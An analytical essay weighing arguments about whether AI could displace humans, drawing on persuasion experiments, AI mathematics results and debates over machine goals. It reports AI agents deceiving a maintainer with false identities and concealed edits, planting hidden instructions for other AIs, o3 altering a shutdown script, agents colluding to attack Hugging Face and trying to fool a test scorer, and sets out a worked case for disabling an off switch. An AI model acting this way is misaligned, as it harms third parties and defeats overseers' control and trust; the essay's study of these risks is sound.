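Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's success. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much people's views changed, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. So the experiments are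 poor evidence that machines understand people unusually well. They fit the simpler explanation that a machine can produce more arguments than a person can in the same time. For the sufficiency argument, the reason for the AI's success may not matter, because a real campaign would not limit its machines to human speed and length.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

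Persuasion was also easier in these experiments than it would be for an AI trying to seize power. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid for their time, and risked at most £1. Their partners were strangers, so the results don't show that an AI could out-argue a friend or a family doctor. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared answers, as a real campaigner might. The social manipulation on Bostrom's list would mean getting particular people to break rules they care about and keeping their support for months, which is much harder than shifting survey answers by 13 points. A shift of that size could still matter in a close election, where small average changes count and one system can talk to millions of voters at once. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

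### A maintainer who refused

A different kind of evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and that funded Hackenburg and colleagues' research. In late July 2026, AISI set a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents, which are models that can take many steps by themselves using tools such as a web browser. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and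 AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Its choices fitted a rough idea of what would reassure a maintainer and what would look suspicious, which is closer to practical mind-reading than answering a test question about a marble. But unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, the maintainer was responsible for rejecting bad proposals and could check this one by reading the code, so a flood of claims would be less effective.

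AISI urges caution about the incident. Agents exceeded the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that normally apply. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. It is unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

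A single refusal also offers little protection. AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance narrowly prevented a worse result. An agent could approach a thousand projects without becoming less persistent, and it would need only one careless maintainer to succeed.

### Cooperating with other machines

In the same test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, even though AISI was assessing the agents independently. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, which later agents found and used. This is cultural learning on a very small scale, since the agent's work remained available after its run ended and others didn't have to repeat it. Earlier that month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated far more extensively when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

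These agents faced an easy kind of cooperation because they all had the same task, so none gained by cheating the others. People want different things, which makes cooperation harder, so societies have developed reputations, contracts and courts. Many copies of a machine with one goal might not need such institutions, but machines working for rival companies or governments would. The few days that AISI describes offer no evidence about how those rival machines would behave.

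Machines also have to know whom to believe. AISI found that an agent had tried to plant hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and carry them out. A machine that readily follows messages from other machines is easy to recruit but also easy to trick. A large group of machines would therefore need a way to tell allies from impostors, as people do by recognizing faces. Computers can use cryptographic signatures for this.

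### Trust is something others give

A machine can learn through training to persuade people and infer what they are thinking, regardless of how they regard it. Trust, legal standing and loyalty, however, exist only if others grant them. A judge who retires can reason as well as she did before, but she can no longer send anyone to prison, and no amount of extra intelligence would restore that power.

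A machine therefore can't become a judge, a treasurer or a general just by getting better at the work. But this supports the missing-capacity argument less than it appears to. Premise B holds that machines lack something and will go on lacking it, while machines will lack authority only as long as people choose to withhold it. Nothing about a machine's construction prevents people from trusting it or giving it legal standing, which companies already have without bodies or feelings of their own.

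People can also give trust by mistake. The agent in the AISI test had no standing with the maintainers, so it invented people who might. A forged identity brings the benefits of trust until someone checks it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks already limit access to many communication systems, and expect the checks to become stricter as AI improves. These checks protect people even if a machine talks better than they do.

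### Borrowing someone else's authority

Premise C of the missing-capacity argument requires the machine itself to have whatever is missing. Trust does not fit that premise well, because people with no authority of their own have often exercised power through someone who had it. A president's adviser needs no votes, because officials carry out the order the president signed and may never learn who suggested it. A machine could have the same influence if the president relied on its advice, and it could get other helpers by hiring or blackmailing them.

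A machine that relies on people for its authority could easily lose it. The president may stop listening, lose an election or tell somebody what is going on. A blackmailed official has a strong motive to find a way out. And if persuasion fades as fast as Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the machine would have to keep persuading its helpers. But human rulers also depend on other people's obedience. No dictator can personally overpower an army, yet many stay in power for decades because each officer expects the others to obey. A machine might face more resistance, since soldiers may be less willing to take orders from software, but it could hide behind a human figurehead whom they already follow.

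The risk of exposure matters most in a secret takeover, where a single loyal or frightened person could reveal the plan. It matters much less if people openly hand power to a machine because its decisions seem better, since they already trust it.

### Obeying systems that nobody loves

People also submit to some systems without feeling any loyalty to them. The political scientist Henry Farrell uses such systems as his model for AI in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. He draws partly on the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that people can process little information by themselves and so rely on outside arrangements to do much of the processing. In a market, a manufacturer who sees that tin has become expensive can use less of it without knowing anything about the mines. A bureaucracy sorts complicated lives into categories that officials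 can act on. Farrell thinks large language models do something comparable for written culture, condensing an enormous amount of it into a form people can use.

Markets and bureaucracies can ruin people without intending anything. Farrell, drawing on the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes them as having drives, such as a tendency to expand, but no purposes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a "category error". On this account, whether a machine could win followers is largely the wrong question, and the relevant history is two centuries of industrial upheaval, in which people repeatedly built vast impersonal systems and then had to fight over how to live with them.

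Farrell intends this as an alternative to stories about superhuman machines, but it also makes one form of displacement easier to imagine. A clerk who rejects a claim because it doesn't meet a form's requirements feels no loyalty to the form. If offices came to depend on models as they now depend on prices and forms, the models' outputs could determine many decisions even though nobody had agreed to obey a machine. People could still change the arrangement in principle, but they might find it as hard as reforming a tax system on which everyone's plans depend.

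The AISI incident somewhat weakens the comparison. To get a result, the agent did something like inventing false witnesses when a regulator objects, which markets do not do. Nobody had suggested the method. Farrell could answer that the evaluators had set the task, as a government sets tasks for a ministry, and that ministries also conceal things to get their way. This holds as long as people choose the goals. It would fail if systems built on these models came to pursue goals that nobody had given them.

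If people keep choosing the goals, it matters a lot which people choose them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it, because the companies can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. A few firms might then shape public opinion more than any newspaper owner has. That could be very bad for democracy, but people would still decide what happens.

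## Whether machines can create anything new

The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments beat champion debaters mostly by packing more claims into each conversation, and it could have learned every one of those claims from people. Its wins therefore don't show that it can create anything new, so creativity is a separate candidate for the capacity that machines lack. If machines can only rearrange what people have made, premise B holds for this part of intelligence, and a machine without human inventors to learn from might eventually run out of ideas.

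### Three kinds of creativity

A creative idea has to be both new and valuable. A random string of letters is new but worthless, and a recipe for bread is valuable but old. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, added surprise to these two requirements in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a creative idea, although Greek geometers had it long before her. Boden described three ways of arriving at one:

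- **Combination** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first compared the heart to a pump.
- **Exploration** finds something new within accepted rules. Bach wrote preludes and fugues in every major and minor key, and they all remained recognizable preludes and fugues.
- **Transformation** changes the rules, which makes ideas possible that the old rules excluded. In the nineteenth century a few mathematicians dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and found geometries in which the schoolgirl's triangle has a different total.

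People who say that machines only recombine usually reason that a language model learns from human work, so whatever it produces must be a rearrangement of that work. If "rearrangement" is defined broadly enough, nothing could refute this claim, but it would also be true of people and so wouldn't distinguish them from machines. Every novel rearranges known words, and Einstein used other people's mathematics. The claim is testable only if it predicts that machines will never do some particular thing.

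The claim that machines cannot create anything new might mean that they only retrieve existing answers. A machine would refute that by correctly solving an unsolved problem. The claim might instead mean that machines only combine known methods. To refute that, a machine would have to produce a method that specialists cannot trace to earlier work and can use on other problems. Or it might mean that machines never change the rules of a field, which would be false if specialists adopted a machine's new concept because it let them ask questions they could not ask before.

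### Open problems in mathematics

An episode in October 2025 seemed to support the claim about retrieval. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems on a website, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

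Bloom later helped build a much better test. From the 652 Erdős problems still listed as open in August 2026, he picked 68 that he thought both difficult and important. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results for five models, each with $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

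Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics, because a model may find a proof but fail to translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its argument took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Two solutions are still enough to refute the claim that machines only retrieve known answers, since nobody knew an answer to any of the 68 problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many through a single release from OpenAI.

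That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly the work of a model that OpenAI had not made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI therefore claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it posed. An average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy.

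Independent checking is far from complete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Between about a third and 42% of the results have Lean proofs, depending on the count. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

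A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt either. The computer checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone must still check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. The written explanation may also not match the code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

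### Known methods or new ones

A solution can be new even if its ingredients are old, so these results do not settle whether machines only combine known methods. The problem whose Lean proof ran to 1.2 million lines is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nearly all mathematicians had long believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. OpenAI reports that its model found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. A system that merely repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture about grids.

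The most celebrated result in the October release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge. The model's 199-page paper rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side, and it has a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Boden's terms that is largely combination, though specialists who had the same two methods had been unable to reach the result.

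Scientific American reports that after an earlier announcement of results by Astra, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, though OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Missing citations can lead readers to overestimate a machine's originality, because they may credit the model with any idea they don't recognize.

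The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) takes the more generous view. In *The Mathocalypse*, he writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. Whether they can is the right test, but it takes time, because some of the papers are so badly written that experts can't follow them.

Evidence for transformation is thinner still. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of the 47-year-old conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which is roughly that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that several new results in this area share one framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. It concludes that AI seems to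 be creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems. But people had long studied the geometry of tensors, so the framework may be an unusually productive exploration of their subject. If mathematicians are still building on it in ten years, the case for transformation will be much stronger.

### Research ideas without a proof checker

Researchers in most fields have to try an idea to find out whether it is any good, though a mathematician can often tell whether a proof is right by reading it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas before anyone had tried them. They asked 49 specialists in language processing to write research proposals and had a language model write others on the same topics. They put all the proposals into a uniform style and gave them to 79 expert reviewers without saying who had written each one.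 On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers recruited 43 specialists to carry out ideas assigned to them at random. Each spent over 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, erasing the model's lead. The human ideas scored higher on several measures, but 43 projects are too few to show that they were really better. Reviewers in the first study had apparently rewarded proposals that sounded new but had weaknesses that only showed up in practice. Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.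 Even with newer models, though, blind ratings of untested ideas would still measure how promising the ideas look.

More recent agents can do the practical work themselves. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, described two case studies in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and researchers may be hard to please when a machine works on their own question. But these authors also knew best what a good answer would look like, and their verdict fits Naam's objection that benchmarks favour work a program can mark.

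It can be hard to tell how much a machine contributed to a discovery, even a valuable one. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have made the decisive step if the group gave it only background, but it was a useful assistant if the group supplied the central idea. A dated record of their exchanges would do more to resolve this than either side's account. There was a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes result, where two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results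 left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

### Writing and pictures

There is no correct poem or painting, so researchers usually ask people which ones they prefer. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) mixed poems by ten well-known poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers without special training did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and they rated the imitations higher. The researchers suggest that the imitations are easier to understand, so readers may have mistaken the difficulty of the human poems for machine-generated nonsense.

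Expert readers are harder to impress, but they sometimes prefer a machine's writing to a person's. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers with graduate training and several AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's versions for both style and quality. However, imitation is a task that suits machines. Extending an existing voice is exploration at best, and the study did not test whether a model could find a voice that nobody had used.

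A test with pictures gave a similar result. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked about 11,000 readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work, and the typical reader got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. The blog's author had chosen the pictures and left out AI images with obvious flaws, so the test shows what a machine can achieve when a human editor judges its work.

Sameness is the more persistent weakness. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with, but those stories resembled one another more. Different models also tend to produce similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and nearly all the answers were versions of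 time as a river or time as a weaver. Using several companies' models may therefore restore less variety than the number of companies suggests.

### Solving, choosing and judging

Nearly all of this evidence is about solving problems that somebody has set. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems, and people also set tasks such as writing a charity appeal or a sonnet in the manner of Byron, or answering a question from an unpublished paper. Choosing a problem worth solving is a different ability. Some mathematicians told Scientific American that a few questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae, they suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply on this point. If the mathematicians are right, machines have begun to choose problems too, though nobody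 outside the company can say how often they choose well.

Judging a result means recognizing whether it is right and how much it matters. Lean can check correctness but not importance, as a case from November illustrates. OpenAI published a model's paper on how quickly computers can multiply matrices, the grids of numbers behind computer graphics and AI itself. One step in the paper was a claim about a simpler task, that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed the claim, which OpenAI had not announced. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the result in the title. Independent experts have yet to confirm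 it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

Many mathematicians care most about this part of the work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter about how AI companies use open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) summarizes their warning that companies may close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, argues more bluntly that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, but solutions are only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI grabbed as much of the credit as it could.

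A machine could displace humans without meeting the medallists' standard. To take control, it would have to solve practical problems, such as getting money, computers and people's cooperation. It would also have to choose which to tackle first, but it could judge the options against its goal, whereas a mathematician looking for a fruitful question has no such standard. And it would have to judge its own plans accurately. The rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies matter here because an agent that mistakes unsound work for sound could make the same mistake about a plan to evade its overseers.

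If people willingly hand over control, machines need even less creativity. Machines that choose the problems and judge the answers, even badly, have the deciding role once people can no longer overrule them. In the same way, a funding agency that lacks imagination still determines which research gets done.

### A rival that copies

In business, the most original company is often not the most competitive. In 2016 Instagram copied "stories", the disappearing posts that Snapchat had invented, and Instagram's head openly credited Snapchat. Within a year, more people were using Instagram's version each day than were using Snapchat. Instagram could succeed without inventing the format because it already had hundreds of millions of users and acted fast.

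AI companies now try to overtake each other in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. These are seven famous problems that include Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's model then needed about 88 hours. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort to overtake it. A machine that learns what people are working on can finish before them without choosing the problem itself.

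A machine that can only copy needs others to produce new ideas. If Snapchat had closed, Instagram, which copied its features, would have had to come up with the next one itself. A machine that had displaced human inventors might likewise stagnate, especially since progress in many sciences also requires new experiments. That would be a poor future, but humans would already have lost control by the time the machine ran out of ideas to copy.

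The best reply to this example is that Snapchat could not switch Instagram off, whereas people would try to stop a machine that tried to seize power, and would deliberately create situations its training had not covered. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives good evidence that this can work. The researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into a strange encirclement that ordinary human players handle easily. People then learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Part of KataGo's skill held only for positions like those it had met in training.

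The attackers could play against KataGo as often as they liked before the match that counted, an advantage that people might lack against a hostile machine. Today's models are also less confined to familiar cases than a Go program is. No training text contained a solution to the Erdős problems that Astra solved, and nobody had suggested that the agent in AISI's test invent supporters for its malicious code. Most surprises that opponents could arrange would call for combining known tactics in new ways, which machines do well.

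However, machines have shown this mainly where failure does little harm. Astra could discard any number of bad proofs in private, and Epoch AI paid for 172 further attempts on problems that Astra never solved. A plan to overpower people can't be tested in the same way, because the first visible failure may alert everyone the next attempt has to fool. The machine would need to handle an unfamiliar situation correctly with little or no practice, and none of these results shows that a machine can do that. If people handed over control willingly, they would have no reason to set traps for the machine.

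## Whether a machine without a body or feelings would have dangerous goals

A machine might be able to overpower people but have no reason to try. Premise 5 of the sufficiency argument, that such a machine would push people aside or people would hand it control, therefore needs its own support. Many critics doubt that a machine would push anyone aside, even if it could act through people or other machines. They think that because it has no body, it can't be hungry, hurt or humiliated, and so has no reason to fight people.

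### Wanting without being alive

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traces feelings to the way living bodies keep themselves alive. An animal has to keep conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, and it feels hunger or pain when something drifts outside them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also links conscious experience to the brain's regulation of a living body. If wanting depends on feelings of this kind, a computer can't want anything, including power, because nothing is at stake for it when a program fails.

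Damasio's best-known patients had brain injuries that dulled their emotions but left their intelligence test scores largely intact. Many of them made disastrous decisions in ordinary life, which suggests that people choose well partly because feelings make some options seem better than others. But a machine can rank options without feelings. A chess program, for example, gives each position a number and plays the move that leads to the best one.

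The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), similarly explains purpose as control that responds to the gap between the current state of the world and a goal state. A thermostat has a purpose in this sense, though nobody thinks it suffers. To displace humans, a machine would need a purpose only in this sense. People trying to stop it would need to know whether it will keep finding ways to reach its goal, not whether it feels anything. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the same point in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections. He responds to the claim that only a conscious AI could be dangerous by saying that the arguments for danger never assumed that machines have experiences.

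The argument from living bodies has a more testable form, which is that a machine with nothing at stake might pursue its goals half-heartedly and give up when a task became hard. Evidence of how real systems behave can count against this prediction.

### No evolved drive to dominate

Pinker argues that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Humans evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, so their ability to reason comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but an intelligent machine need not have those goals.

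The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued the same, including in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In a post that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun writes that people evolved the desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into AI.

This is a good answer to the view that intelligence produces ambition by itself, since plenty of very clever people have no wish to rule anybody. It is less convincing as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose. Training is also a kind of selection, so if evading limits raises a system's scores, that habit can grow stronger. A machine that doesn't value control for its own sake might still seek it, because control is useful for getting other things.

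### A task that will be interrupted

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker comes close to the same claim when he separates being smart from wanting something. He infers that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate people, while Bostrom infers that it need not want anything good for them. Both are right, but the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it can't establish how likely a bad goal is.

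Alexander Kruel, a critic whom Yampolskiy cites, argues that companies develop AIs as products rather than picking them at random from all possible minds, and that a product that fails to understand and do what people mean will lose to one that does. Yampolskiy replies that a product can beat its competitors and still be far from perfect, as the poor quality of most software shows.

Some steps are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described them in 2008 as basic drives that advanced AI would tend to have, and Bostrom calls them instrumental goals. Suppose a library tells a machine to index 10,000 letters and rewards it only for a finished index. The work takes ten hours, but a technician will switch the computer off after six. The machine estimates its chances of finishing as follows.

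| Option | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Work until the computer goes off | 0% |
| Ask the technician to wait | 50% |
| Move to another computer and continue there | 80% |
| Disable the switch | 90% |

If the machine picks the option with the best chance of finishing the index, it disables the switch. It has no fear of death, and it may do nothing to stay on once the index is finished. Its options would rank in much the same order for any other ten-hour job, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expect machines with very different goals to behave alike in this respect. The machine would also have a reason to stop the technician from changing its task to indexing maps, since that would leave the letters undone. More computers and money would also help it finish.

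The conclusion depends on what the machine's goal includes. Suppose the library subtracts a penalty *c* for acting without permission. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.9 − *c*, and asking is worth 0.5, so the machine asks if *c* is more than 0.4. But if the penalty applies only when somebody notices, and the machine expects that to happen one time in ten, disabling the switch is worth 0.9 − 0.1*c*, and the machine asks only if *c* is more than 4. A machine too weak to disable the switch would ask whatever its goal, so good behaviour from weak systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

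LeCun finds this kind of story implausible. If someone tells a robot to fetch coffee and it destroys everything in its way, he writes, its engineers must have been extremely talented to build it and extremely careless to leave out obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy thinks LeCun is ignoring research on why such drives appear without anyone programming them in. The point about safeguards is the stronger part of LeCun's argument, but it depends on engineers being able to foresee what they have to guard against.

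A simple version of the library's problem arose in 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the shutdown program to keep running, even when told to allow the shutdown. It could have been acting on a survival instinct, or it could have mishandled a conflict between the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In either case, such behaviour could prevent a technician from turning a system off.

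Stopping one technician is still far less serious than displacing humanity. Indexing 10,000 letters is a finite job, and a machine that has finished it has little reason to take over the world. It might want more computers to recheck the count, since it can always be slightly more certain. But a machine has a much stronger incentive to keep people from interfering if its goal has no natural end, such as keeping a company profitable.

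### The paperclip maker's common sense

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only objective, making paperclips, has no natural end, and which uses up all the Earth's resources in making them. In a similar example from Stuart Russell, people tell a machine to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it does so by reducing the human population to zero.

Mitchell thinks both stories rest on a mistaken picture of intelligence. They seem to assume that a machine could be superintelligent, with all the speed and precision of a computer, but lack basic humanlike common sense. In her view, nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and objectives. This applies her wider argument about integrated intelligence to goals. If she is right, a machine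 able to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to understand that people don't want the planet turned into paperclips.

Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but so dim that it misunderstands a simple request. He writes that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

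He is surely right on the second point. Today's language models interpret loose requests well, and one that planned to eliminate humanity to cut emissions would hardly be doing so because it misread the request. But Bostrom's story does not need a misunderstanding. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature intended and use that knowledge to find a loophole. Similarly, a machine could know that its makers never meant it to do something and do it anyway, because its training gave weight only to the result, not to their intentions.

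Pinker's point about balancing goals has the same gap. An intelligent system can balance the goals it has, but by his own account, intelligence does not supply those goals. If human welfare isn't among them, the system won't consider it when balancing them.

Mitchell could answer that understanding and caring develop together, so a machine can't understand without caring to some degree. The human evidence is mixed. Damasio's patients lost good judgment along with emotion, which supports her, but some people with psychopathy feel very little for others and still plan and persuade competently. Her cautious claim about integrated intelligence is a reason to doubt Bostrom's and Russell's examples as predictions, but relying on it for safety would require the stronger claim that understanding is impossible without caring.

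### The attack on Hugging Face

People who disagree about such scenarios disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what would cause it to do harm, and less about present facts or values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Six chains of reasoning rested on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, while 14 involved a misaligned superintelligence with goals that leave no place for humans. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists over existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the pattern suggests that cases of real misbehaviour should matter to both sides.

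In the largest such case, in July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each task named a program and a weakness in it, and the agent had to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the named weakness did not let anyone in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another notes in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They broke into its servers and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*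 (2026), obtained limited private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research systems. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

A machine with nothing at stake can evidently persist for days at a hopeless task. The agents clearly did not tend to give up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet this 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

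Early accounts described a fairly innocent motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data and may not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR's investigators concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and cared less about stealing answers, and that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers as a motive.

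The agents already had the flags, because within hours they had worked out how to calculate them without breaking into anything. But they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the named weakness, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort could not have improved the agents' results.

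This is awkward for Pinker, because the agents combined skill and foolishness in the way he considers self-refuting. They found previously unknown security flaws, yet misunderstood the test they were taking. The incident partly supports Mitchell, since a little common sense might have prevented it, but the agents harmed Hugging Face despite their poor judgment.

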